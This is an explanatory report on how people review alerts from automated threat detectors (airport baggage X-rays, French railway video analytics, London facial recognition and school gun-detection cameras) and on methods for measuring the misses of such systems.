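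Screeners also have to take the sampled images seriously. A screener can tell that an image without a frame comes from the random sample, and after a few hundred harmless ones he may barely look at it. An airport could use human-first review, so that sampled and flagged images look alike at first, or add some test images to the sample. A short training session at the start of a shift might also help. In Wolfe's 2013 experiment, new screeners found more of the rare threats after a block of images in which half contained a threat and they received feedback.

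None of these safeguards stops screeners from dismissing true alarms. If screeners dismissed half of the true alarms on bare explosives, as the 122 screeners did with one detector, a maximum hit rate of 80% would fall to 40%. The airport could avoid this by sending every explosives alarm straight to secondary search.

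## Alerts from video cameras

The reviewer of a video alert sees a still or a clip of a few seconds, often shot from a distance. Staff can search a doubtful bag at a table, but the person in a doubtful video may have left before anyone, possibly an armed police officer, can take a closer look.

Staff cannot watch every camera. SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 cameras, 20,000 in stations and 50,000 on trains, and only a few dozen people to watch them, according to the official evaluation of a French trial of video analysis software (Comité d'évaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées*, 2025). If 50 people were on duty at once, each would have 1,400 cameras to watch. Most of what the software misses therefore goes unseen unless someone on site notices it.

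### Watching without software

People miss many threats even on the few screens they can watch. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes an experiment in which Judith Gelernter, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, showed 108 people two hours of simulated surveillance video. The screen was split into four quadrants that rotated through ten indoor views, showing each for a minute at a time. After half an hour of training, participants spent most of the session counting and classifying the hats that people in the video wore. They also had to click to call the police whenever they saw a threat.

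Gelernter randomly divided the participants into three groups of 36 and showed the groups 2, 9 and 25 threats respectively. The group with two threats missed about 45% of them, while the group with 25 missed 25%. Most of the missed threats were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife.

The result fits the prevalence effect, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The group with two threats had only 72 chances to detect one (36 × 2), and those two events may have been harder to see than the average of the 25. Counting hats also took up much of the participants' attention, so a guard with no other task might miss fewer threats. However, guards usually have other work and longer shifts. Even a guard who caught every threat on four camera views would cover only a tiny part of a network like SNCF's.

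### Reviewers who see marked segments

Content moderation provides some evidence on whether marks help people review video. Moderators decide whether a video breaks a platform's rules, usually without time to watch all of it. In *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested two kinds of hint on Google's moderators. The first was a line graph along the video's timeline, with peaks where the software suspected a violation. The second marked suspicious segments on the timeline, and the moderator could accept or reject each one. The researchers set the threshold for marking a segment to catch as many violations as possible while keeping at least 40% of the marked segments correct.

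The paper compares the decisions of ordinary moderators with those of more experienced ones, whose judgement it treats as correct. On a sample of normal traffic, the line graphs raised precision by 9.8% and recall by 1.4%. Adding marked segments raised precision by a further 10% and recall by 5.6%. These are relative gains, so a 5.6% rise from a recall of 60% would bring it to 63.4%. The paper doesn't give the starting values. The marked segments also covered 18 rules instead of seven, so some of the improvement may have come from the wider coverage rather than the marks.

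Moderators accepted 35% of the marked segments, close to the share the researchers expected to be correct. Of the segments that moderators reported, 56% did not overlap with any mark. Deodhar and colleagues take both figures as signs of little automation bias. The acceptance rate does suggest that moderators checked the marks. The 56% figure is weaker evidence, because moderators could report many segments of their own and still find fewer unmarked violations than they would have found without any marks. Overall recall still rose, so the marks prevented more misses than any they may have caused.

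The study is four years old, and its moderators worked under conditions that probably made the hints more useful than they would be in security. Moderators could replay a video, and no one was in danger while they decided. Between 13% and 20% of the videos with hints broke a rule, so moderators regularly saw correct hints, whereas a school guard may work for years without seeing a correct alert about a gunman.

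### The French trial

France has published some of the most detailed field data on video alerts. A law of May 2023, passed for the 2024 Olympics, allowed software to analyse camera footage at large sporting, recreational and cultural events until March 2025. Four organisations used the software: the Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP, and the city of Cannes.

The Comité d'évaluation distinguishes between technical errors and alerts that are correct but useless. For example, if the software correctly reports a person on the tracks, but that person is a maintenance worker with permission to be there, no one needs to respond. The table counts only technical errors as false and separately lists the alerts that the operator considered relevant.

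| User and period | Type of alert | Alerts | False | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Person in a forbidden area | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 270 | 168 (62%) | 21 |
| SNCF, six events | Person in a forbidden area | 893 | 233 (26%) | not given |
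| SNCF, six events | Abandoned object | 629 | 423 (67%) | not given |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 42 (10%) | not given |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Movement in the wrong direction | 21 | 0 | not given |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 3 (43%) | not given |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Sudden crowd movement | 2 | 0 | not given |

RATP's software produced 2,085 alerts during the Olympics. Of these, 75% were technically correct, but only 14 (0.7%) were relevant, partly because the stations had an exceptional number of security staff who were already dealing with whatever happened there. With normal staffing, some of the same alerts might have been relevant.

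The table also shows that results depend heavily on the kind of event. A person on a railway track is fairly easy to define, although the software sometimes mistook people on the platform for people on the track, because their heads and shoulders overlapped the track in the flat image. Whether a bag has been abandoned depends on who owns it and where that person is. The software could not tell people apart, so it could mistake a passing stranger for the owner. It also flagged station furniture, puddles and cleaning equipment. Of SNCF's 102 technically correct alerts for abandoned objects during the Olympics, 81 were for cleaning or maintenance equipment. More seriously, the software sometimes classified people who were sitting or standing still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects.

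The Comité d'évaluation reports that more than 80% of SNCF's 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct. This would require about 685 correct alerts for people in forbidden areas during the Olympics alone, but the committee counts only 660 such alerts across all six events, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

Some of the low error rates also reflect the alert settings. Operators often asked for a density alert only when more than ten people were packed more densely than five per square metre. RATP set the speed threshold for sudden crowd movements so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. A high threshold reduces false alerts, but it also means that a period without alerts is little evidence that the software can recognise a dangerous crowd. The operators rarely had anyone watch the same footage to count the events the software missed.

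### Too many alerts in Cannes

Cannes had the worst experience, with the software raising 37,194 alerts during the city's film festival. Staff processed 25,639 of them, and none required an officer to go to the scene. Staff did not process the other 11,555, so nearly a third of the alerts served no purpose, even if some were correct.

Testing went better at later events in Cannes. The city and its supplier, Videtics, chose lower-mounted cameras, spent longer on the settings and raised the alert threshold. Staff discouraged by the first test found the later alerts manageable, although many were still wrong. The software did not learn from its mistakes during the trial, so the improvement came mostly from how people set it up and used it.

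Cannes was also the only participant to test gun detection. Wintics, the main supplier to the other operators, had decided its own software was not good enough for this. At the festival, the Cannes software mistook outstretched arms, and even a person scratching their nose, for guns. It also missed some guns that police officers were legally carrying. At the Christmas market, it detected soldiers' rifles and children's toy pistols, but still confused bag straps and pushchairs with guns. Only one alert at any Cannes event led officers to check the scene, where they found a blunt sword that someone had won at a funfair stall.

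### What the alerts led to

The Comité d'évaluation found very few cases in which staff had to intervene in a problem they would have missed without the software. The Paris police had one, an intrusion near the Olympic site at Vaires-sur-Marne. But 55 of their 431 alerts during the Paralympics prompted the command room to take some action. SNCF intervened three times during the Olympics, once during the Paralympics and three times at earlier events. RATP passed 62 cases to its security control room, a few of which led to an intervention.

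The software was most useful where few people were on site. At Vaires-sur-Marne, it monitored a large uninhabited island with no permanent patrols, though wind-blown branches and animals caused many false alerts there. SNCF left the software off at stations where no officer could arrive in time, because an alert that someone is crossing the tracks is of little use if help is several minutes away.

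Alerts showed staff the image and the type of event, but no box around the suspicious person or object, so staff had to work out for themselves what had triggered them. In this respect the alerts were like the indirect cues in the baggage experiments. SNCF's staff sometimes had trouble finding the reason for an alert. RATP would have liked a visible mark, but SNCF preferred staff to analyse the image without being influenced by one. Neither company tested its preference. The experiment with chocolate moulds suggests that a box would reduce errors if it were usually in the right place. That may be the case for people on tracks, but it is doubtful for abandoned bags.

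Most of the staff, including five of SNCF's six video operators, wanted to keep the software. The Comité d'évaluation judged its operational value limited but real. The French Sénat considered the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. According to Dumortier (2026), in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, members of parliament and the evaluation committee reached a less favourable conclusion, that the software did not contribute significantly to the security of the Games. The Assemblée nationale has since discussed using such software at the 2030 Winter Olympics.

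### Face-recognition alerts in London

Checking a face-recognition alert is harder than checking whether someone is on a railway track, because the reviewer has to decide whether two images show the same person. For their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed officers making this decision at six trial deployments. The software compared passers-by with a watchlist and raised an alert when a face was similar enough. Officers then decided whether the match was credible and whether to stop the person.

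Of the 42 alerts that Fussey and Murray could analyse, officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to act on 26. They lost four of those people in the crowd. Identity checks on the other 22 showed that the system had correctly identified eight and misidentified 14. Human review therefore raised the share of confirmed matches from 19% of all alerts (8 of 42) to 36% of the people stopped (8 of 22).

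If all 16 rejections were right, officers removed just over half of the known false alerts (16 of 30). That helped, but most of the stops still involved the wrong person. Fussey and Murray thought officers tended to assume they should intervene once the software reported a match.

The Metropolitan Police preferred to measure errors as a share of all faces scanned, which gave a rate of about 0.1%. This is compatible with Fussey and Murray's figure because hundreds of people walked past for every alert. The police rate measures a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged, while Fussey and Murray's shows how far an officer should trust an alert. The trials ended in 2019, so neither rate is a sound basis for judging newer software.

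### Antioch: a gun that no monitored camera saw

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. Gun detection software from the American company Omnilert was analysing footage from the school's existing security cameras but raised no alert.

Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* includes Omnilert's explanation that there were cameras at the location, but the student did not brandish the gun in view of any camera "running visual gun detection". This leaves open whether another camera could see the gun, because a school may run the software on only some of its cameras. Omnilert has since recommended that schools enable the software on every eligible camera where feasible.

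At Antioch, no reviewer received an image, so better review would not have helped. Neither would a lower threshold on the cameras running the software. More camera coverage might have helped, but only if a camera had captured the gun early enough. An alert at the first shot would have left 17 seconds, too little time for police to arrive. Critics of the school system's security told Undark that metal detectors, which the school did not have, would probably have detected the gun at the entrance.

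### Lawton Chiles: a clarinet that passed human review

In late 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into a "code red" lockdown after ZeroEyes software flagged a student's clarinet as a suspected gun. The company's own analysts review images of suspected guns before it alerts schools or police. Jacobs writes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the analysts were supposed to confirm the alert, so this human check apparently failed.

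The analysts were working under poor conditions for catching such an error. They see an image only after the software has classified an object in it as a gun, and ZeroEyes says their screens stay blank otherwise. Undark reports a claim that such systems need less than five seconds to capture an image, have someone validate it and send officers. That would give an analyst less time than the roughly six seconds a screener typically spends on a bag.

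The principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the student was carrying the clarinet like a rifle. ZeroEyes did not accept that the alert was a mistake. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post that it was better to send police than not to. On that view, the analyst was not certain that the object was a gun but thought the possibility was enough to justify sending police.

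The public can't easily judge whether this policy works. The district pays $250,000 for the service, but Jacobs reports that officials declined to say whether it had ever stopped a real threat.

### Kenwood: a cancelled alert that still brought police

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student who had been eating crisps was waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged something in his hand as a gun, and the company's monitoring team agreed. An Omnilert spokesman said in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* that the image "closely resembled a gun being held" and still looked like one to most people. Police showed the image to the student, who said it looked like a bag of crisps.

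What happened next appears in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
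| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed guns at the students, handcuffed them and searched them, but found no weapon. A later CBS News report, *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, places the cancellation after the search, but the district's timeline, which the police department endorsed, places it 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

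Three people looked at the alert and correctly rejected it within two minutes, although the vendor's team had just confirmed it. But the alert had already gone to other people. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that 15 people had received it, five from the school system and ten from the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. The district says that it sends these copies only for awareness and that its safety office decides whether to call the police.

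The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the text cancelling the alert. The principal reported to investigators trying to contact safety staff and noticing the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

Sending an alert to many people makes this failure more likely. If each of 15 recipients had a 2% chance of missing a cancellation, independently of the others, at least one would miss it 26% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁵). Most people who missed it would do nothing, but one call is enough to bring the police. The district could avoid the problem by sending copies only after its safety office has validated an alert. Under the official procedure, this would not delay the police, but staff in the building would lose a minute or two of warning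 if the gun were real.

The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, train staff twice a year, and have them use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The district told investigators it had trained administrators before switching on the system, but it had no attendance records to prove this. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports a finding that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators and police partners in November 2025.

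The student is Black, and his grandfather believes race played a part. The inspector general found no evidence of bias and noted that the software does not use race or gender. Even without race as an explicit input, a detector could make more errors with some skin tones or clothing. To test this, investigators would need to compare how often the software flags harmless objects held by students of different races. They would also need to examine how principals and police officers act on the alerts, since they could treat the same image differently depending on who is in it.

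### The Kenwood lawsuit

On 17 November 2026, four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board, the principal, the district's safety director and police officers. No court has ruled on the claims. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, the complaint alleges that the alert had a 90% confidence rating and that the district had set up the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's own team approved an alert. If so, the district's reviewers could cancel an alert only after it had gone out.

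The complaint also alleges that the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the student without acknowledging the cancellation, and that the two exchanged joking messages afterwards. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, reports the allegation that at least six police cars arrived and that officers forced all four students to their knees. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the lawsuit states that the officers had the picture but did not examine it before drawing their guns, which, if true, means they missed a last chance to check the alert.

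Accounts differ on whether the principal had seen the cancellation. The students' lawyer says the principal overrode it, which implies a deliberate decision, but according to the inspector general, the principal hadn't seen it. The difference may matter a great deal in court. It also affects the remedy, because a clearer cancellation message would help a principal who overlooked the first one but not one who disagreed with it.

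The school district and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that what happened to the students should not have happened and that it was truly sorry for the fear they experienced. It argued that its system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst outcome, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". In 2025, the company had told CBS News that the system "operated as designed". The system could have operated as designed and still led to something that should not have happened, since the design left the final decision to the district. However, Omnilert's own team had also looked at the crisps and confirmed a gun.

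### How often alerts in Baltimore County are right

The district has received thousands of alerts since it bought the system in 2023. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% required notifying the police, The Baltimore Banner reports. The lawsuit treats the rest as false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* also puts false positives at 99% and contrasts this with Omnilert's claim that its software can tell guns from phones and tools.

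The inspector general's finding does not quite support that reading, because software that flags a police officer's holstered pistol has correctly detected a gun even though nobody needs to call the police. At RATP, for example, three-quarters of alerts were technically correct but fewer than one in 100 were relevant. The proportion in Baltimore County could be quite different. The detector's PPV for situations that need police is below 1%, but its PPV for guns is unknown without a count of alerts that involved real guns.

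The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. If this is right, and the software monitors the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted, each camera produces a false alert about once every two years. Even at that low rate per camera, the district gets a false alert every two hours on average.

The district's safety officials see enough of these alerts to learn that nearly all are harmless. A principal presumably sees only those from one school, and so has less experience to draw on when judging an alarming image. This may help explain why the officials and the principal reacted so differently. The difference in volume also makes the cry-wolf effect a bigger risk in the central office, where an alert about a real gun would arrive among thousands about harmless objects.

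### ZeroEyes' 4,000 alerts

ZeroEyes has published one of the few national figures. An executive told KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, that the company had sent clients about 4,000 alerts so far in 2026, and that more than 160 had led to police apprehensions. The company said an apprehension does not necessarily mean an arrest.

By these numbers, police detained someone after about 4% of the alerts, but the share of alerts that were correct could be lower or higher. It could be lower because police can detain someone after a false alert. The Kenwood student was holding a bag of crisps, yet that alert could have counted as one that led to an apprehension if it had come from ZeroEyes. The share could also be higher than 4%, because police may not detain someone who carries a gun legally or who leaves before officers arrive.

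The 4,000 alerts may also include different kinds of message. A private school in Las Vegas told KTNV that it had not had a "real activation" but had received notifications about only somewhat suspicious objects. If ZeroEyes counts these notifications as alerts, the total includes many cases in which the company never claimed to have found a gun, and dividing 160 by 4,000 would make its gun alerts look less reliable than they are.

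The figure also omits the flags that ZeroEyes' analysts dismissed before the company sent an alert. Without the number of dismissals, nobody can tell how accurate the software is or how much the analysts improve it. The company does not say how many guns its software missed, and it may not know, since nobody reviews the unflagged footage.

Other counts of successes have similar gaps. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns", without separating the two. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms. This is good evidence that such software can find guns in actual use, but to calculate the hit rate, a district would also need to know how many guns passed in front of the cameras. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that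 firearm detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how successful they are in the real world.

### When to forward a doubtful image

Both companies defend sending out doubtful images by arguing that missing a gun is far worse than raising a false alert. The cost rule for bags supports this in principle, but the right threshold depends on who receives the alert. If missing a gun would be 1,000 times as bad as making a school safety officer look at a harmless image, it would be worth forwarding any image with more than about a 0.1% chance of showing a gun. If the same image would send armed police straight to a student, and missing a gun would be 50 times as bad as sending them by mistake, the threshold would be about 2%.

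A vendor can therefore forward almost anything to a school that will check the image first, but should be much stricter when police respond directly to its alerts. The numbers are invented, and people will disagree about how to weigh a terrifying police stop against a small chance of preventing a shooting. But a school needs to decide what each alert will trigger before it can set a sensible threshold.

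Schools that rely on their own staff for this check need someone available whenever the software is running. The Kenwood alert came after seven in the evening, and three officials still reviewed it within two minutes. If nobody had been available, the district would have had to either send police on the vendor's judgement alone or leave the alert unanswered.

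## Measuring misses when real threats are rare

The makers of gun detection software cannot tell how many guns their cameras missed, and airports have the same problem with weapons in bags. Secondary searches reveal false alarms, but staff seldom open cleared bags, so the checkpoint's records list a bag with an undetected knife as harmless.

An airport cannot calculate a hit rate from its records of detected threats, because it does not know how many threats arrived. A checkpoint that found 40 knives last month may have found nearly all the knives that came through or only a third. To measure misses, someone has to either send a known number of threats through the checkpoint or open bags that would otherwise pass.

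### Threat image projection

Threat image projection (TIP) supplies threats as pictures. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes how it works:

1. The system selects 1–4% of the bags that pass through the scanner (2.9% at the airport she studied).
2. It takes a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item from a library and merges it with the image of the bag at a random position.
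3. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether it projected one.
4. If it did, the projected item disappears and the screener inspects the image again, because the bag may also contain a real threat. If it did not, the bag goes to secondary search.
5. The system records each projected item as a hit or a miss.

Airports usually calculate each screener's hit rate every six months. At many European airports, a screener whose rate falls below the minimum has to retrain and pass a test before reviewing X-ray images again.

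TIP produces far more data than any other method. Buser analysed 1.2 million projected items that 728 screeners saw over four years. But an individual's score still depends partly on luck. When a score can lead to retraining, Buser recommends a reliability of at least 0.8, meaning at least 80% of the variation between screeners' scores reflects real differences. In the first six months, reaching 0.8 took 158 projected items per screener. In the last six months it took 351, and 85% of screeners had seen fewer than that.

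The scores had become less informative because nearly everyone's hit rate had risen, leaving less difference between good and weak screeners. Buser thinks screeners had more likely come to know the stored items than become better at finding threats. Sterchi and colleagues compared items that screeners knew from training with unfamiliar ones and found that familiarity can matter a great deal. Buser suggests replacing part of the library regularly, for example 10% a year.

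Projected items also make threats much more common, and the prevalence effect suggests that screeners find a larger share of them as a result. Because TIP runs during normal work, it may make screeners more alert to real threats too, so the score is not necessarily misleading. But that benefit may not extend to a weapon that looks unlike anything in the library.

### How realistic the projected items are

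A projected item is a poor test if screeners can tell that it is artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images containing projected items from an airport's single-view machines. In 17% of the images, the item appeared to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe. In 15%, it lay at an odd angle to everything around it. At least one of these faults appeared in 24% of the images.

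Screeners also judged that 26% of the images showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Altogether, 34% of the images had a visible fault or an unrealistic scene. These problems were more common when the system projected the item onto loose things in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%).

In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed the same images to 83 other screeners to test whether the faults make threats easier to detect. Items that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find, perhaps because a screener notices this fault only after seeing the item. Odd angles, however, raised the hit rate by about 6.5 percentage points. Only about one image in six had this fault, so removing it would raise the airport's overall miss rate from 11.7% to just 12.8%.

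Bags and trays with little clutter distort the score more because they are easy to screen. The detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers left those images out. They therefore recommend projecting more items onto fuller bags, which would also reduce the visible faults.

An alternative is to record an image of a complete bag with a threat already inside and show screeners that image in place of a real passenger's bag. Staff can check such images in advance and add images of harmless bags to measure false alarms. The method works only where screeners cannot see the bag itself, as in hold baggage screening.

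### Whether the software marks projected items

An airport that uses detection software needs to know whether the software marks projected items. If the software analyses the scan before TIP adds the item, it cannot mark the item, and the score measures how well screeners find unmarked threats. If the software analyses the merged image, or the library stores a mark with each item, the score can measure the screener and the software together, but only if the software responds to a projected item as it would to a real one. An explosives detector needs realistic X-ray readings, so an item that looks right to a person may not be enough.

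In the 2022 experiment with bombs in electronic devices in trays, screeners found 40% of the unmarked bombs but 54% of all bombs. If an airport's projected items were never marked, its TIP score would be similar to the 40% figure and understate how well screeners and software detect threats together.

Screeners using such a system could also learn to ignore frames. Nearly all the explosives they see at work are test items, and most test items are projected. The earlier estimate that 10–18% of explosives alarms are correct from the screener's point of view is based on the software flagging projected items. If it never flags them, almost every frame a screener sees is a false alarm, and the cry-wolf effect is likely to get worse.

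Under image on alarm only, if TIP adds test items only to images that the screener will see, the score excludes every threat that the software does not flag. A screener can then have an excellent score at a checkpoint that misses many threats.

Manufacturers may handle this differently, so a buyer should ask at what stage the system adds the item and whether the detection software then analyses the image. The problem is easier to solve with complete prerecorded bags, because the software can analyse the original scan in advance.

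### Covert tests at one airport

In a covert test, someone posing as a passenger tries to take a real prohibited item, or an inert bomb, through the checkpoint. This tests the scanner, the software, the screener and the secondary search on a physical object. At the airport Buser studied, the quality control team chose the items, and the airport changed the testers regularly so that screeners would not recognise them.

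Screeners found the item in 79.5% of 1,194 covert tests at the X-ray positions, a lower rate than for projected items. But screeners whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had 48% higher odds of passing a covert test, which is the difference between finding 80% of the items and finding about 86%. TIP can therefore help identify weak screeners, even though it overstates their hit rates.

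A covert test score also depends heavily on how hard the tests are. Buser's statistical model implies that, at one of the airport's checkpoints, an average screener would find a gun in about 81% of the easiest tests, 60% of the harder ones and 35% of the hardest. The quality team reviewed the difficulty ratings after each test, when it probably knew the result, so the true differences may be smaller. Even so, an airport could raise its score by choosing easier tests.

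Covert tests of gun detection cameras are harder to run safely because an alert about a replica gun could bring armed police. A school could keep alerts from leaving the building during a test, but the test would then leave out the vendor's analysts and the police response.

### American results since 2015

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) conducts covert tests of TSA checkpoints. The inspector general's office testified that it had designed its 2015 tests to examine the whole checkpoint under real conditions (DHS OIG, 2015). It found failures in technology, procedures and human performance, with consistent results at every airport. Roth (2016), then the inspector general, told a Senate committee that the tests had evaluated both screeners and the TSA's automated target recognition software, which marks suspicious places on body scanner images.

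The detailed results are classified. IFSEC Global reports a 95% failure rate for 2015, but this figure does not appear in the testimony. Even if it is correct, it is not the miss rate of baggage screening software, because the tests included body scanners. It also cannot be compared with the 20.5% of covert tests that screeners failed at Buser's airport, because the items, testers and difficulty were different.

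DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) again reported weaknesses in screener performance, equipment and procedures. It made eight recommendations but published no figures. According to Good Morning America, the TSA accepted the findings. IFSEC Global called the results poor but a dramatic improvement. The official summary gives too little information to confirm that.

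Later publications are no more specific. GAO (2019) reviewed the TSA's own covert testing but left the test results out of the public version. An undated HSToday article reports that the inspector general also found weaknesses in staff, procedures and equipment for checked baggage, but it gives no details.

The inspector general issued another classified report on checkpoint tests on 1 November 2025. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, investigators had raised serious concerns, including whether passengers were being allowed to keep their shoes on before the technology was ready. DHS restricted one key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. In March 2026, the TSA had still not formally responded to the inspector general. There is a good case for keeping detailed failure rates from the public, since they could help an attacker, but DHS's restriction also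 kept a finding from the agency that was supposed to act on it.

The American tests support the claim that checkpoints can fail even with modern equipment and trained staff, but they do not measure how often software and screeners fail together. When a test item gets through, the software may have missed it, a screener may have dismissed a correct alarm, or an officer may have overlooked the item during the search. To tell these failures apart, testers need to save the image, the software's marks and the screener's decision for every test.

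### How much sixty tests can tell

Covert tests take staff and preparation, so an airport may have only a few dozen results with which to judge a new system. If h is the observed hit rate and n is the number of tests, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(h × (1 − h) / n)

With 60 tests and a hit rate of 75%, the margin of error is 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 64% to 86%. Halving the margin would take four times as many tests. The margin for the 1,194 tests that Buser analysed is about 2.3 points.

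Comparisons are even less certain. If an airport runs 60 tests before installing new software and 60 afterwards, the margin of error for the difference between two hit rates near 75% is about 15 percentage points. A real improvement of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

Dividing the results into groups widens the margins further. If the software marks 45 of the 60 test items, only 15 unmarked ones remain. A hit rate of 40% on those 15 would have a margin of about 25 points. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Sixty tests with the same four items would be weak evidence about other items, however many screeners took part.

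### Random searches of cleared bags

An airport can look for real misses by searching a random sample of the bags it would otherwise let through. To measure the software's misses, staff should sample from all unflagged bags, including those the screener rejects. To measure the misses of the software and the screener together, they should sample only bags that both cleared. In either case, the screener should decide on a bag before learning that it is in the sample.

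For bombs, these searches will almost certainly find nothing. The rule of three shows how much can be concluded from that. If a share p of the bags contains a threat, the chance of finding none in n searches is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest threat rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

highest threat rate ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 searches without a find, the threat rate in the sampled group is probably below one in 1,000. At five minutes each, the searches take 250 hours. This limit would be useful for knives but is far too coarse for bombs, because a rate just under one in 1,000 would still mean almost 1,000 bombs per million bags.

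Suppose one bag in 100,000 contains a bomb and the software misses every one. An audit of 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged bags would still have a 97% chance of finding no bomb, so a useless detector would almost always pass. To show that fewer than one bag in 100,000 contains a bomb, staff would have to search 300,000 bags and find no bombs, which would take about 13 working years. Even that would not establish the detector's hit rate, because it could mean that no one had tried to bring a bomb.

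Random searches work much better for common items. Suppose one bag in 100 contains a forgotten pocket knife and the checkpoint finds 80% of these knives. About two in every 1,000 cleared bags would still contain one, so searching 3,000 cleared bags would turn up about six. Analysts could combine those six with the number of knives the checkpoint stops in normal operation to estimate that its hit rate is between 65% and 92%. This range is wide, but the estimate comes from real passengers' bags.

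The calculation assumes that the search finds every threat. If officers find only 90% of threats, the upper limit when they find none rises from 3/n to about 3.3/n. A hurried search can make a checkpoint look safer than it is.

### When d' gives the wrong answer

When screeners become more willing to reject bags, d' can fall even if they recognise threats as well as before. In the experiment by Sterchi and colleagues, d' for unfamiliar prohibited items fell from 1.63 to 1.27 when screeners were told to reject doubtful bags, although they found more of these items. An airport that judged the instruction by d' would have concluded that it made screeners worse. The measure d_a, which allows scores for threats to vary more than scores for harmless bags, fell only from 1.28 to 1.19, a difference that could be due to chance. A', another common measure of sensitivity, had the same problem as d'.

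To calculate d_a, researchers need s, the ratio of the two spreads. In a second experiment, Sterchi and colleagues had 122 screeners rate their confidence in every decision and estimated s from the ratings. These ratings indicate how the hit and false alarm rates would change if a screener needed more or less suspicion to reject a bag. The average s was 0.54. Because s may differ between tasks, the researchers recommend calculating d_a with s at both 0.5 and 1. When s is 1, d_a equals d'.

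The choice of measure can change how an experiment is interpreted. In the 2022 experiment with electronic devices, d' for unmarked bombs was similar in trays (1.1) and bags (1.0), which suggested that the main difference was screeners' greater reluctance to reject images of bags. With s at 0.5, d_a is 0.5 for trays and almost zero for bags, which suggests that screeners could hardly recognise the bombs in bags. Sterchi and colleagues suspect that s moves closer to 1 when threats are very hard to detect, so d' may be more accurate here, but the published averages are not enough to decide.

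TIP often cannot provide either measure, because many systems record how many bags a screener rejects but not how many of those bags were harmless. A screener can therefore improve a TIP score by rejecting more bags. An airport could correct for this by recording the result of each secondary search and using it to estimate the false alarm rate.

### What a buyer or regulator should ask for

An overall hit rate conceals why threats get through. A buyer or regulator should ask for separate hit rates for threats that the software marked, threats in images with no mark, and threats in images where the software marked only something harmless. Here are invented results for two airports where screeners may clear alarms on screen:

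| Of 100 threats | Airport A | Airport B |
|---|---|---|
| Software marks the threat | 80, of which screeners stop 60 | 60, of which screeners stop 54 |
| Software marks nothing | 18, of which screeners stop 9 | 36, of which screeners stop 14 |
| Software marks only a harmless object | 2, of which screeners stop 1 | 4, of which screeners stop 2 |
| Total stopped | 70 | 70 |

Both airports stop 70% of threats, but they need different remedies. Screeners at Airport A dismiss 20 correct marks. If every flagged bag went to secondary search, and the search found every threat in those bags, Airport A would stop 91 threats and Airport B only 78. Airport B would gain more from software that marks more threats, or from screeners who search unmarked images more thoroughly.

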